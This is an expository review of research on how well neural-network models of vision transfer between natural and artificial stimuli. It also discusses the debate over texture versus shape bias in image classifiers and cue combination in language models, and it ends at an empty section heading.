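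In one of these effects, a regular series of flashes stops and some ganglion cells fire when the next flash was due. Another is a burst of activity when a moving bar suddenly reverses. People rarely see either display, but the computations that the network needed for natural scenes were enough to produce both effects. This makes it less likely that the effects reflect something the retina does only in laboratories. *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* describes how researchers then analyzed such a network and found simpler computations that could combine to produce the effects. The network shows that no special mechanism is needed, but the retina might still use a different mechanism from the network's.

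In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) tried this in mice on a much larger scale. They trained one network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in the visual cortex of eight mice watching natural videos. They then froze the central part of the network and fitted the rest to four new mice, again with natural videos. They tested it on still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise and fields of moving dots, none of which they had used for training.

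With 16 minutes of video from a new mouse, the median corrected correlation for the drifting patches exceeded 0.55. Networks trained from scratch on the new mouse alone needed more than an hour of video to do as well. A correlation of 0.55 corresponds to about 30 per cent of the explainable variance, so the network was still far from fully explaining how these neurons respond to stripes.

The network did better on the measurements that physiologists usually make with such stimuli. Wang and colleagues measured the preferred orientation of some 30,000 neurons, first in the mice and then in the network, using the same moving noise. For the 11 per cent of neurons that were strongly tuned in the network, the two measurements typically differed by 4 degrees. With a looser criterion that admitted 43 per cent of the neurons, they differed by 7 degrees. Unrelated measurements would typically differ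 by 45 degrees. The comparison leaves out the weakly tuned majority, for which a preferred orientation means less.

This successful transfer is stronger evidence against a separate laboratory mode than a failure would be for one. A model can fail to transfer because it omits a mechanism, as Rust and Movshon argued, but it's much harder to see how a network fitted to natural videos could recover thousands of preferred orientations if the stripes had put the cortex into a different mode.

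### Photographs and synthetic images in the human brain

The Natural Scenes Dataset, which hundreds of research projects have used, contains brain scans of eight people looking at more than 70,000 photographs of natural scenes. For *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2026) scanned the same eight people while they looked at 284 other images, most of them artificial, such as coloured noise, single words and spiral gratings. "Out-of-distribution" in the title means unlike the inputs a model was fitted on.

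The researchers passed each image through a neural network trained to classify images, then predicted the activity at each point of the cortex as a weighted sum of the network's features. They fitted the weights using the photographs. Predictions were worse for the new images in both early and later visual areas. Noise can't explain the drop, because the new images gave clearer signals. The stimulus accounted for 36 to 80 per cent of the variance in single responses to the new images, compared with 20 to 60 per cent for the photographs.

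However, part of the gap came from the scanning sessions rather than the images. The first analysis used photographs from the same sessions for fitting and testing, while the synthetic images necessarily came from a different session. When the researchers separated the sessions for photographs too, the score for photographs fell by 6.5 percentage points and the score for synthetic images hardly changed, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

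Synthetic images also revealed differences between models that were barely visible with photographs. Gifford and colleagues compared features from AlexNet, an older network, with features from a vision transformer, a newer type. On photographs, the two differed by at most 10 percentage points anywhere in the cortex, and AlexNet was ahead in the early areas. On synthetic images, the transformer was ahead in both early and later areas, by up to 25 points. Similarly, ratings of damaged photographs had not revealed the error in Martinez-Garcia and colleagues' Model A.

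Predictions worsened gradually, with no sharp border between natural and artificial images. They tended to be worse for classes of image that evoked brain responses farther from those to the photographs, though the rank correlation was a modest −0.36. In another analysis, the researchers set aside an unusual cluster of photographs and fitted the models to the rest. Predictions for the unusual photographs were worse than for ordinary ones but better than for synthetic images. A model fitted to one collection of natural scenes may therefore fail on others, which is Brunswik's problem of choosing what to sample.

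### Why transfer may work better in one direction

In the cortex of cats and macaques, models built from responses to natural stimuli were more widely useful than those built from responses to artificial ones. In the marmoset's retina, models built from responses to noise were more widely useful for most cell types. Wang and colleagues and Gifford and colleagues tested transfer only from natural stimuli to artificial ones, so their results can't show which direction is easier. The studies also differ in species, stage of vision and type of model. There is already evidence against a simple rule that one class of stimuli transfers better than the other.

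Natural stimuli have the advantage of being more varied. Jaini and Burge point out that natural images with the same speed or depth differ from one another far more than the artificial stimuli that researchers commonly use. A model fitted to natural images is therefore fitted to many combinations of contrast and detail, some of which will resemble the images it is later tested on. Natural films can also engage mechanisms that noise does not, such as the surround in the retina. This may matter even more in the second visual area, V2. *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2* describes synthetic textures with the statistical structure of natural ones, and noise with the same mix of orientations and spacings but without that structure. V1 neurons respond equally to the two on average, while V2 neurons respond more to the textures, so mapping V2 with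 the noise alone would miss much of what drives it.

Natural films are also less varied in that they contain little fine detail compared with white noise. A model fitted to films may therefore get a cell's response to fine detail wrong with little effect on its score until it is tested on noise. Suppose coarse detail causes 95 per cent of the variation in a cell's responses to films but only 50 per cent of the variation in its responses to noise. A model that captures the effect of coarse detail perfectly and misses that of fine detail entirely will explain 95 per cent of the variation for films and 50 per cent for noise. The model is equally wrong about fine detail in both cases, although the lower score on noise looks like poor transfer. Vystrčilová and colleagues similarly say of their own results that a small drop in the score on films need not mean a small change in the receptive field.

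The amount of data can produce a similar effect. Vystrčilová and colleagues used the same number of frames of noise and film, but successive film frames resemble each other, as do neighbouring points within each frame, so the film can constrain a model's weights less. An earlier network trained on natural videos had done poorly with synthetic stimuli. When Wang and colleagues pooled data from eight mice, predictions improved for every kind of stimulus they tried, which they attribute mainly to the larger training set. Training on natural scenes can also make up for some missing data. *Efficient coding of natural scenes improves neural system identification* reports that a model predicted retinal responses to noise better when part of it also learned to encode natural scenes, and that scrambled scenes helped less.

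Rust and Movshon would look first at the type of model, and much of the evidence supports them. David and Gallant changed the model and nearly doubled the share of responses it explained, using the same films and the same recorded responses. Heitman's model failed on natural stimuli even after it was fitted to them. Where a filter changes between noise and films, a model with the right threshold or gain control might fit both with the same settings, and the asymmetry would then disappear. This is still a prediction in most of these cases, because the researchers compared simple filters or large networks, not the full corrected model that Rust and Movshon had in mind.

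Karamanlis and colleagues describe two ways to build such a model of the retina. One is to study each mechanism with its own artificial stimulus and then combine the mechanisms, but they interact; for example, surround signals change how the centre adds up light. The other is to fit the whole circuit at once to natural scenes, but as of 2022 nobody had done that with a model detailed enough to match the retina's actual parts.

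A compromise is to fit one model to a cell's responses to both kinds of stimulus. *A Virtual Retina for Studying Population Coding* did this for 492 mouse ganglion cells. It fitted each model to noise and some natural scenes together, then tested it on drifting gratings and the remaining scenes. If one set of parameters predicts a cell's responses to all these stimuli well, there is no need to assume that the cell works differently for each.

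### Real objects and pictures of them

In these experiments, "natural" meant a photograph or a film on a screen. In Wang and colleagues' study, for example, mice ran on a treadmill with their heads fixed, 15 centimetres from a monitor. Photographs and films lack some of the depth cues of solid objects, and viewers cannot pick up the objects shown.

In 2011, Jacqueline Snow, Jody Culham and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at real objects and at pictures of them. The researchers used a common test of what a brain region responds to. When people see the same thing twice, activity in regions that process objects usually falls the second time, which researchers take as a sign that the region has registered the repetition. This effect was strong for pictures but weak or absent for real objects.

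The result means that a standard method developed with pictures may not work the same way with real objects. It does not show that these regions fail to recognise real objects, and because scanner measurements are noisy, a weak effect is hard to distinguish from none. A model that predicted the response to every photograph in the Natural Scenes Dataset could still mispredict the response to a real cup on a table.

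Snow and Culham reviewed this and later work in *The Treachery of Images* (2021) and concluded that both behaviour and brain activity differ between objects and their images. They recommend that researchers continue to build up from simple stimuli, but also start from real situations and remove features one at a time. A stereoscopic picture restores depth but can't be grasped. A transparent screen in front of a real cup puts it out of reach while barely changing the view. If the repetition effect returned behind the screen, it was likely weak for real objects because they could be grasped; if it stayed weak, depth would be a better explanation.

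## Texture-shape conflict images and neural networks

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both indicate a cat, so a neural network's correct answer does not show which of them it used. Since 2018, researchers have tried to find out with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. People and networks classify these images very differently, but researchers disagree about what that shows about how networks recognise ordinary photographs.

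### A cat with elephant skin

Most of this work concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass an image through successive layers of small filters and apply each filter at every position. Researchers usually train them on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built CNNs that could not relate distant parts of an image. Even when each unit received input from a patch only 9 pixels wide, the correct category was among the network's five highest-ranked categories for 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs. This result challenged a common view that CNNs combine edges into parts such as wheels, and parts into whole shapes.

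In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested whether ordinary CNNs also depend on such small-scale detail. They began with black silhouettes and line drawings, which contain little or no texture. CNNs did much worse on these than people did, but CNNs often fail on any image that looks very different from their training photographs. The researchers therefore wanted images that were statistically similar to photographs but had conflicting shapes and textures.

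They made them by style transfer, which uses a trained CNN to separate the "content" of one picture from the "style" of another. For a photograph of a cat, the content is the response of each filter at each position in the image. For a close-up of elephant skin, the style is a set of numbers, one for each pair of filters i and j:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Fᵢ(p) Fⱼ(p),

where Fᵢ(p) is the response of filter i at position p. Because the sum covers all positions, these numbers record which features occur together but not where. A computer then adjusts the pixels of a new image, step by step, until its content is close to the cat's and its style is close to the skin's. The result is a cat covered in grey wrinkles. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, classified one such image as an Indian elephant with a probability of 64 per cent.

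Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, covering 16 categories that included cats, cars, bottles and chairs. Man-made objects often have no distinctive surface, so the texture for "bottle" was a picture of many bottles side by side. The researchers kept only pictures that all four of their CNNs classified correctly. They made five images for each combination of a shape category and a texture category, for a total of 1,280. In 80 of these, the shape and texture categories were the same, which left 1,200 images with a real conflict.

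Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and told them that there was no right or wrong answer. For both people and networks, the shape bias is

shape bias = n_S / (n_S + n_T),

where n_S is the number of answers that match the shape and n_T the number that match the texture. If 200 answers match the shape, 600 match the texture and 400 match neither, the shape bias is 200/800, or 25 per cent. The 400 other answers do not count.

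People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent, compared with 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16. Ten other people still showed a substantial shape bias when told to ignore the shape and report the texture. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, later showed 240 of the images to children and adolescents aged 4 to 15, who also relied heavily on shape.

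Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. After training on these images, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81 per cent. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76 to 60 per cent, but a version trained on both sets and then further on ordinary photographs did slightly better than the original. The researchers concluded that texture bias comes from the training data and is not built into CNNs.

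### What else the images contain

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticize style transfer for applying the texture to the background as well as the object. If the cat fills a third of the picture, the elephant skin covers three times the cat's area. A CNN gathers local evidence from every position, so the texture has an advantage it would not have in a photograph of a real animal.

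Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* by masking out the textured background. Shape bias rose consistently and substantially across 86 networks. For ordinary networks, changing only the test images in this way raised shape bias about as much as training on stylised images. Part of the rise may come from the plain background making the object's outline easier to find, rather than from the removal of texture.

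Geirhos and colleagues had seen a sign of this in 2018. In a control experiment, they cut silhouettes out of texture pictures and placed them on a white background. The networks showed a weaker texture bias on these images than on those made with style transfer. They considered the result hard to interpret because the silhouette images did not separate shape from texture as clearly.

Burgert and colleagues also object that the "texture" contains pieces of shape. A texture made from many chairs includes chair backs and legs, and some of these remain after style transfer. A network that answers "chair" may have recognised part of a chair. Geirhos and colleagues defined texture as a region whose statistics are the same from place to place, and accepted that such a region can contain small shapes. By their definition, a crowd of bottles is a texture.

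A third objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to match shapes. Huber and colleagues also used icons, so their results with children do not rule out this effect. The objection does not affect the networks' scores, but it makes the gap between networks and people less certain.

People may also have chosen the shape because they could not tell what the texture was. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which 88 people tried to identify the shape in some of the images and the texture in others. Agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. People's shape bias of 96 per cent is less surprising if they can't recognise many of the textures. That explanation can't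 account for the networks' answers, which matched the texture much more often.

### Removing a cue instead of opposing it

Burgert and colleagues preferred cue suppression, weakening or removing one cue and measuring how much performance falls. They used 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths away fine detail but preserves strong edges. They disrupted an object's overall layout by cutting the photograph into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the squares. Shuffling a six-by-six grid also broke up smaller parts, which they call local shape. They removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale.

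Twenty people saw the photographs for a fifth of a second and chose their answers from an alphabetical list of words instead of from icons. The table gives the percentage of their accuracy on intact photographs that people and two differently trained versions of ResNet-50 retained in the experiment by Burgert and colleagues.

| What the researchers disrupted | Standard ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with modern training | People |
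|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Overall layout (3 × 3 shuffle) | 83.2 | 94.3 | 96.5 |
| Local shape (6 × 6 shuffle) | 27.6 | 61.8 | 76.3 |
| Texture | 79.5 | 86.7 | 97.9 |
| Colour | 92.4 | 94.8 | 99.9 |

The standard network kept about 80 per cent of its accuracy without most of the fine texture, but only 28 per cent without local shape. Disrupting local shape also reduced people's accuracy the most, but they kept 76 per cent of it. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias.

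The scoring slightly exaggerates the gap between networks and people. A network's answer counted as correct only if its probability was above 0.5, whereas people could be unsure and still be marked correct. When the researchers accepted the network's best guess, the figure rose from 28 to 36 per cent.

Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges where the squares meet. To test the effect of these edges, the researchers drew the same borders on unshuffled photographs. With an eight-by-eight grid, the standard network scored 54 per cent with the borders alone and 7 per cent with the full shuffle. The borders alone therefore cause a large loss in accuracy, but they do not explain all of the loss from shuffling. They hardly affected a newer CNN, ConvNeXtV2, which scored 91 per cent with the borders and 35 per cent with the shuffle.

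### How texture can win when shape is enough

A network can classify nearly every conflict image by its texture and still recognise most objects when the texture is removed. Suppose a network adds up the evidence for each category and outputs the category with the most. In a photograph of a cat, shape contributes 2 units of evidence for "cat" and texture contributes 3, while no other category gets more than 1. The network outputs "cat". If a researcher replaces the cat's texture with elephant skin, the network outputs "elephant", by 3 units to 2. If the researcher instead removes the texture, the network still outputs "cat", by 2 units to at most 1.

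In another network, shape might contribute only half a unit. This network would also answer "elephant" in every conflict, so both networks would have a shape bias of zero. Without texture, however, it could no longer recognise the cat. Cue suppression would detect this difference because it tests whether the remaining evidence is enough, while the conflict test only measures which cue is stronger.

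The slant experiments could use conflicts to measure the strength of each cue because perceived slant can fall anywhere between 30 and 36 degrees. There is no category between "cat" and "elephant", so a network's answer has to follow one cue or the other, much as people's percepts do in large conflicts. If the contribution of shape rose from 2.9 units to 3.1, overtaking that of texture, the shape bias would jump from zero to 100 per cent, although the network had barely changed.

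Real scores fall between these extremes because the evidence varies from image to image. Suppose shape still averages 2 units and texture 3, but each varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.92. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of 1.3, and shape outweighs texture in 22 per cent of conflicts, the same rate Geirhos and colleagues found for ResNet-50. Yet shape alone provides more than 1 unit, enough for a correct answer, on 86 per cent of images.

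This does not explain why shuffling the small squares was so harmful. If texture contributes 3 units, a network should do well without any shape at all. Burgert and colleagues suggest that local shape may have been behind the networks' answers in the conflict test too. Suppose the outline contributes 2 units, pieces such as an ear or a paw contribute 2, and fine texture contributes 1, while another category can get up to 1.5. The four results then follow:

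- Style transfer replaces the pieces and the fine texture, so the new texture's category wins by 3 to 2.
- Smoothing removes the fine texture and leaves 4 units, which is enough.
- Shuffling large squares removes the outline and leaves 3 units, which is also enough.
- Shuffling small squares removes the outline and the pieces, and the 1 unit left is too little.

These figures are invented, and others would fit equally well. But they show that the two groups may be describing the same network and disagreeing about whether a small piece of an object belongs to its shape or its texture.

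### How much did the experimenter remove?

A network's loss of accuracy depends on how much it relied on a cue and how much of that cue the experimenter removed. Burgert and colleagues' comparison was uneven because, by their own measures, smoothing at nearly the strength they used left about half of the texture, while the six-by-six shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the two kinds of damage on one scale. They described each image by a fixed set of features that did not come from any of the tested networks. They then divided the spread between categories by the spread within them, which gives a number J that is high when the categories are easy to tell apart. Their index of damage is

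1 − J_damaged / J_intact.

If J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the index is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues weakened texture by blurring the images and disrupted shape by bending them as if they were printed on a rubber sheet. At equal values of the index, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from bending. The researchers concluded that these CNNs rely more on texture, the reverse of Burgert and colleagues' ranking.

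Putting the damage on one scale may not be the main reason for the reversal. In a preliminary test that did not match the damage, four of the five CNNs already lost more accuracy from blurring than from bending. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64 per cent of its accuracy after blurring and 72 per cent after bending. The new way of disrupting shape may account for much of the difference, because bending, unlike shuffling, keeps neighbouring parts of an object connected. Blurring also damages shape by softening outlines. When Burgert and colleagues measured a similar blur, it left about a third of the texture and two thirds of the shape.

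The index is also limited because it measures how much harder the categories are to separate using one set of features, and a CNN may use others. Jiang and colleagues accept that their conclusion depends on these features and on the ways they altered the images. So neither study gives a ranking of shape and texture that holds for every method of removing them.

### What the shape-bias score leaves out

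Shape bias is a ratio, so networks with very different abilities can have the same score. In an example from Kim and colleagues, one network identifies the shape in 8 per cent of images and the texture in 2 per cent, while another identifies them in 80 and 20 per cent. Both have a shape bias of 80 per cent. A network's score can also rise because it gets worse at identifying textures. When Kim and colleagues stored the numbers inside CNNs with less and less precision, the networks became less accurate, but their shape bias on the stylised images went up.

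The usual scoring also ignores most of a network's possible answers. Suppose its best guess for an image is "rabbit", followed by "cat" and "dog". If the test allows only cats and dogs, its answer counts as "cat". With all ImageNet categories allowed, the average CNN gave the right shape for 4 per cent of the conflict images and the right texture for 21 per cent. With restricted answers, the figures were 20 and 30 per cent. For the same images, these averages give a shape bias of 16 per cent when all categories are allowed and 40 per cent when answers are restricted.

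Kim and colleagues propose a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, with 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten categories have a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. The researchers made each cue as pure as they could. People agreed much more about what they saw, with scores of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

The new test ranks all the network's possible answers and scores each image as one divided by the rank of the correct answer. If the correct answer comes first for one image, second for another and hundredth for a third, the average is (1 + 1/2 + 1/100)/3, or about 0.50. The test gives separate averages for shape and texture, so a network can do well or badly on both. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 by this method, almost evenly balanced between texture and shape, compared with 0.77 on the stylised images.

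But that does not show the older figure was wrong. The new test no longer puts conflicting cues in the same object, so it measures how well a network recognises each cue by itself. In the earlier example, the network might answer correctly from shape alone or from texture alone, even though its answer matches the texture whenever the two conflict. The balance between shape and texture also depends on which categories are used, since hourglasses may be easier or harder to recognise by shape than strawberries are by texture.

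Kim and colleagues support their test by showing that it gives the results they expected from different training methods. For instance, they expected that training networks to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to images would not affect shape preference. This training had no significant effect in the new test but raised shape preference on the stylised images. Matching the expectation is weak support for the test, because the expectation might be wrong.

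Doshi and colleagues developed a direct test of whether a network uses the arrangement of an object's parts. They used an image generator to make 16 square pieces that form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. At each step the generator adjusted the pieces to improve both pictures. Because the two pictures contain the same pieces, a network can't tell them apart by counting local textures. The network gets credit for a pair only if it identifies both pictures, so guessing among the nine possible categories would succeed about once in 81 pairs.

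ResNet-50 identified both pictures in 17 per cent of pairs. Brendel and Bethge's networks, which were restricted to small patches, did so in 1 to 6 per cent, so the details where pieces meet are not enough to solve the task. Training on stylised images greatly raised shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. Across the 86 networks, the correlation between shape bias and the score was 0.64, so shape bias accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation. A high shape bias therefore does not reliably show that a network recognises how the parts of an object fit together.

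### Squares, circles and small networks

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, replied to the critics of texture bias with much simpler images. Each was 28 by 28 pixels and contained either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots. The objects varied in size and position, and the background had no texture. Small networks trained on 5,000 examples learned to tell the two apart, which they could have done by shape or texture alone.

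Kayyam then swapped the textures. The networks classified the dotted squares and striped circles mostly by texture, although shape had perfectly predicted the class during training. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the conflict and suppression tests agreed. The background can't explain the conflict result, and a pattern of dots contains no pieces of a square. Kayyam concludes that texture bias comes from the design of CNNs, whose filters respond to small areas and whose later layers discard exact positions. *Position*, the accompanying conference paper, argues that most evidence for shape bias reflects local fragments of objects rather than their overall structure.

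The experiment is good evidence that networks can rely on texture over shape even when the images don't have the flaws of style transfer. But the result depends on how easy each cue is to learn. A square 10 pixels wide covers 100 pixels, and a circle of the same width covers about 79, so the two shapes differ in only about 21 pixels near the corners. Stripes and dots differ throughout the object. A network trained to tell a star from a bar, filled with two faint and similar textures, might well rely on shape. In the texture-only test, the texture also filled the entire image, so it covered a much larger area than it had on any object in training.

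The experiment also does not show that convolution is the cause. The networks Kayyam tested did better with texture alone than with shape alone, and they included a multilayer perceptron, a simple network without convolution. One altered CNN, in which fewer units were active at once, relied more on shape, but the improvement did not carry over to textured digits and clothes. The networks were also small and trained for only ten passes through the images, so they may not behave like a large network trained on photographs.

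Changes in training can greatly alter the shape bias of a CNN, even when its design stays the same. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated the development of human sight from birth to age 25. Their training images began blurred, with weak colours and faint contrasts removed, and gradually approached normal. The shape bias of ResNet-50 on the stylised images rose from 34 to 90 per cent. Another version, designed to favour accuracy, had a shape bias of 70 per cent and classified ordinary photographs slightly better than the network with standard training.

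Kayyam responds to such results by arguing that training can change a network's answers without giving it a better grasp of shape. The anagram scores support this for stylised training. They give less support to the idea that design decides everything, because two vision transformers with the same basic design and nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet scored 24 and 78 per cent. The higher-scoring one had learned to match images with text. Lu and colleagues also tested their networks on abstract shapes formed by the layout of ordinary scenes. A ResNet-50 with their training recognised 36 per cent of the shapes, compared with 9 per cent for the standard version, so its gain extended beyond the conflict images.

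### Monkeys and solid objects

The contrast researchers often draw between texture-biased networks and shape-biased brains does not fit monkeys well. Zaidi and Kar (2024), in *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision*, trained two macaques to choose between pairs of object categories, then tested them on Geirhos and colleagues' images. When shape and texture agreed, the monkeys were right on 80 to 89 per cent of trials. When an elephant shape had the texture of chairs, they chose the elephant on only 14 per cent. Guessing between two answers would give 50 per cent, so the texture drew them away from the shape rather than just confusing them.

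That pairing was an extreme case, and accuracy varied widely between combinations. The study tested only two animals, so it can't establish how strongly macaques in general prefer either cue. But the researchers also recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, an area critical for recognising objects, and its activity partly matched the monkeys' pattern of errors. Strong reliance on texture in a conflict can therefore occur in macaques, whose visual system scientists widely use as a model of the human one, as well as in artificial networks.

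The kind of shape information in an image also matters. A silhouette shows only an object's outer contour, while a solid object also has inner contours, shading, and shadows on the sides facing away from the light. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) used computer models to make 120,000 images of objects with substituted textures, seen from many angles. Only some of the images included shading and shadows.

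People were much better than any of the networks at classifying these images by shape. When the images included shading and shadows, the gap was smaller and the networks' texture bias was weaker. Tests that rely on outlines may therefore underestimate how much shape information a network can use in a photograph of a solid object.

However, adding shading and shadows helped people mainly with unusual views of an object, where the outline is a poor guide, while it helped networks most with the usual views. Cutler and colleagues argue that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional structure, while networks treat it as another surface pattern, much like texture. If they are right, a network can give more answers that match an object's shape without representing that shape any better.

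## When conflict inputs show what a network normally uses

Two networks can give the same answers to every ordinary photograph and every full texture-shape conflict and still use different cues. Take the network from the earlier example, which adds 2 units of evidence for "cat" from the animal's shape to 3 from its fur. If elephant skin replaces a share p of the fur, "cat" gets 2 + 3(1 − p) units and "elephant" gets 3p, so "cat" leads by

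5 − 6p.

The lead is 5 units on an ordinary photograph (p = 0). On a full conflict (p = 1), it is −1, and the network outputs "elephant".

Another network might switch between cues, classifying images by shape alone unless the texture is mostly that of another animal, and then by texture alone. Its lead for "cat" would be 5 units when fur dominates and −1 when elephant skin does. A test with full conflicts would class both networks as texture-biased. That label fairly describes how the adding network recognises ordinary cats, but the switching network recognises them by shape.

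An experimenter can distinguish the two networks with other inputs. With 10 per cent elephant skin, the adding network's lead falls to 4.4 units, and if the experimenter smooths away the fur without replacing it, the lead falls to 2. The switching network's lead stays at 5 in both cases. Both networks still answer "cat" each time, so the experimenter has to look at the scores. Most classifiers convert scores to probabilities so that the lead is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two categories' probabilities. A lead of 5 makes "cat" about 148 times as probable as "elephant", and a lead of 4.4 about 81 times. The lead can take any value between −1 and 5, so it can show small changes in the evidence that don't change the answer.

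### From a full conflict to normal use

Replacing all the fur lowers the lead by 6 units in both networks. This full conflict measures the average effect of texture from p = 0 to p = 1, whereas normal use is the effect of a small change in texture near p = 0. The effect near p = 0 is 6 units per unit of p in the adding network and zero in the switching network. The average equals this effect only if the network combines the cues by the same rule over the whole range.

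A conflict can show what a network normally uses only if two other conditions hold. First, the replacement must change only the texture. If it also blurs the outline or makes the picture unlike any photograph, some of the fall in the lead has another cause. Second, the test images must resemble the ones the claim is about, since a weight measured on cats against a white background may not hold for cats in long grass.

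### Checks from the human experiments

In the slant experiments, the same program drew the conflict surface and the consistent surface beside it. For a network, the equivalent of the consistent surface is a cat's shape with another cat's fur, applied by the same style transfer that applies elephant skin. Suppose a network recognises the cat in 90 per cent of photographs, 60 per cent of images restyled with cat fur and 25 per cent of images restyled with other textures. Restyling alone accounts for 30 of the 65 percentage points lost between the photographs and the conflict images, which leaves 35 for the conflict. The few images in Geirhos and colleagues' set whose shape and texture categories match could serve as a baseline.

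*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) shows why such a baseline matters. The researchers tested whether 25 vision transformers separate an object from its background by shape. They used photographs to fit linear probes, which judge whether an image patch belongs to the object from a weighted sum of the network's internal activity at that patch. They then tested the probes on versions of the photographs in which random textures or plain colours filled the object and the background. Most probes still worked well, and several lost no accuracy.

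Most of the transformers trained to recognise objects did substantially worse on the altered images. The drop was mainly on images with plain colours and much smaller on those with random textures, although both remove the original texture. Reliance on texture might explain some of the loss, but some may come from the odd look of flat colour. Redrawing each object in the same cut-out style with its own texture would show how much the flat colour contributes.

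Another check is to measure the weights with small conflicts, as in perturbation analysis, and use them to predict what the network does with unaltered images. In the adding network, a conflict of 10 per cent lowers "cat" by 0.3 units and raises "elephant" by 0.3, so the experimenter can predict a lead of 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 units for an ordinary photograph in which the fur is only half as clear. In the switching network, small conflicts have no effect, so the predicted lead is 5. If such predictions hold across many photographs, the weights describe normal use. The photographs need clear outlines, because distance and poor focus weaken shape as well as texture.

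*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) reports a related test on nine language models. In one task, a model estimated the position of a marker on a line as a number between 0 and 1. It received the line as a picture, as a row of text characters, or as both. The researchers used the scatter of the answers to each version alone to calculate how an ideal observer would weight the two, then compared that weighting with the model's answers when it had both. A prompt can leave out the picture, whereas a display that isolates disparity for a human observer always contains some texture.

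Having both the text and the picture did not always help. Llama-4 Maverick did best with both in all three tasks that offered them, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o improved in two of the three. GPT-5 Mini read the text almost perfectly but combined it with the picture inefficiently. An ideal observer that read the text this well would give the picture almost no weight, so the picture presumably made GPT-5 Mini's answers worse. A model's accuracy with one cue therefore doesn't show how it will combine that cue with another.

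Ma and colleagues also checked whether models adapt in the right direction. For instance, when a picture is blurred, an ideal observer should rely less on it and move its estimate towards the middle of the range seen so far. More accurate models generally showed stronger signs of this behaviour. But the score counts only the direction of each shift, so a model could get a perfect score with shifts of the wrong size.

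The human experiments also suggest that answers matching neither cue should be reported separately. When Kim and colleagues let networks choose from all ImageNet categories, about 75 per cent of the average CNN's answers matched neither cue, so a shape bias calculated from the rest would describe only about a quarter of the conflict images. Those images may be unusual, for example because style transfer left one cue especially clear.

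Some answers match neither cue, and comparing how often they occur on conflict images and on the consistent baseline, where a cat has cat fur, would help to explain them. If they are equally common on both, restyling probably causes them. If they are much more common on conflict images, the disagreement between cues disrupts recognition. Some may be compromises between the cues, as "da" may be in the McGurk effect, and discarding them from the score would hide this.

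### Where the comparison with people fails

People regularly encounter real conflicts between cues, such as pebbles sorted by size or a voice that comes from somewhere other than the moving lips. Evolution and experience can therefore favour sensible responses to conflict, including causal inference. A network trained on photographs in which shape and texture agree gets no training on such conflicts. The adding network and the switching network would make the same errors on those photographs, so the training data favour neither, and a network's response to a cat in elephant skin is a by-product of training for something else.

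The switching network seems contrived, because a network never trained on conflict inputs is unlikely to have learned a special rule for them. But a network can behave similarly without such a rule. Suppose the evidence for each category is still the sum of shape and texture, but can't exceed 2.5 units. An ordinary cat reaches this limit even if half its fur fades, and with no fur at all, "cat" still gets 2 units. In a full conflict, "elephant" gets 2.5 units from texture and beats "cat", which gets 2 from shape. The network then looks texture-biased, although removing all the fur from an ordinary cat would only slightly reduce the evidence for "cat".

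The contrast with people is also a matter of degree. Training photographs probably include some cue conflicts, such as stone lions and plush elephants, and the more they include, the more training shapes the network's response to such conflicts.

Researchers can keep a network's connections fixed during testing, so networks, unlike human observers, need not pick up new habits during an experiment. But language models could still adapt during a session in Ma and colleagues' study, because each prompt included earlier trials and the model's own answers.

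Researchers also have to define reliability differently for networks. A person's estimates vary when they see the same surface twice, but an image classifier normally gives the same image the same scores every time. Researchers therefore have to measure variation across different images, which mixes noise with consistent errors about particular images.

### Comparing activity inside networks

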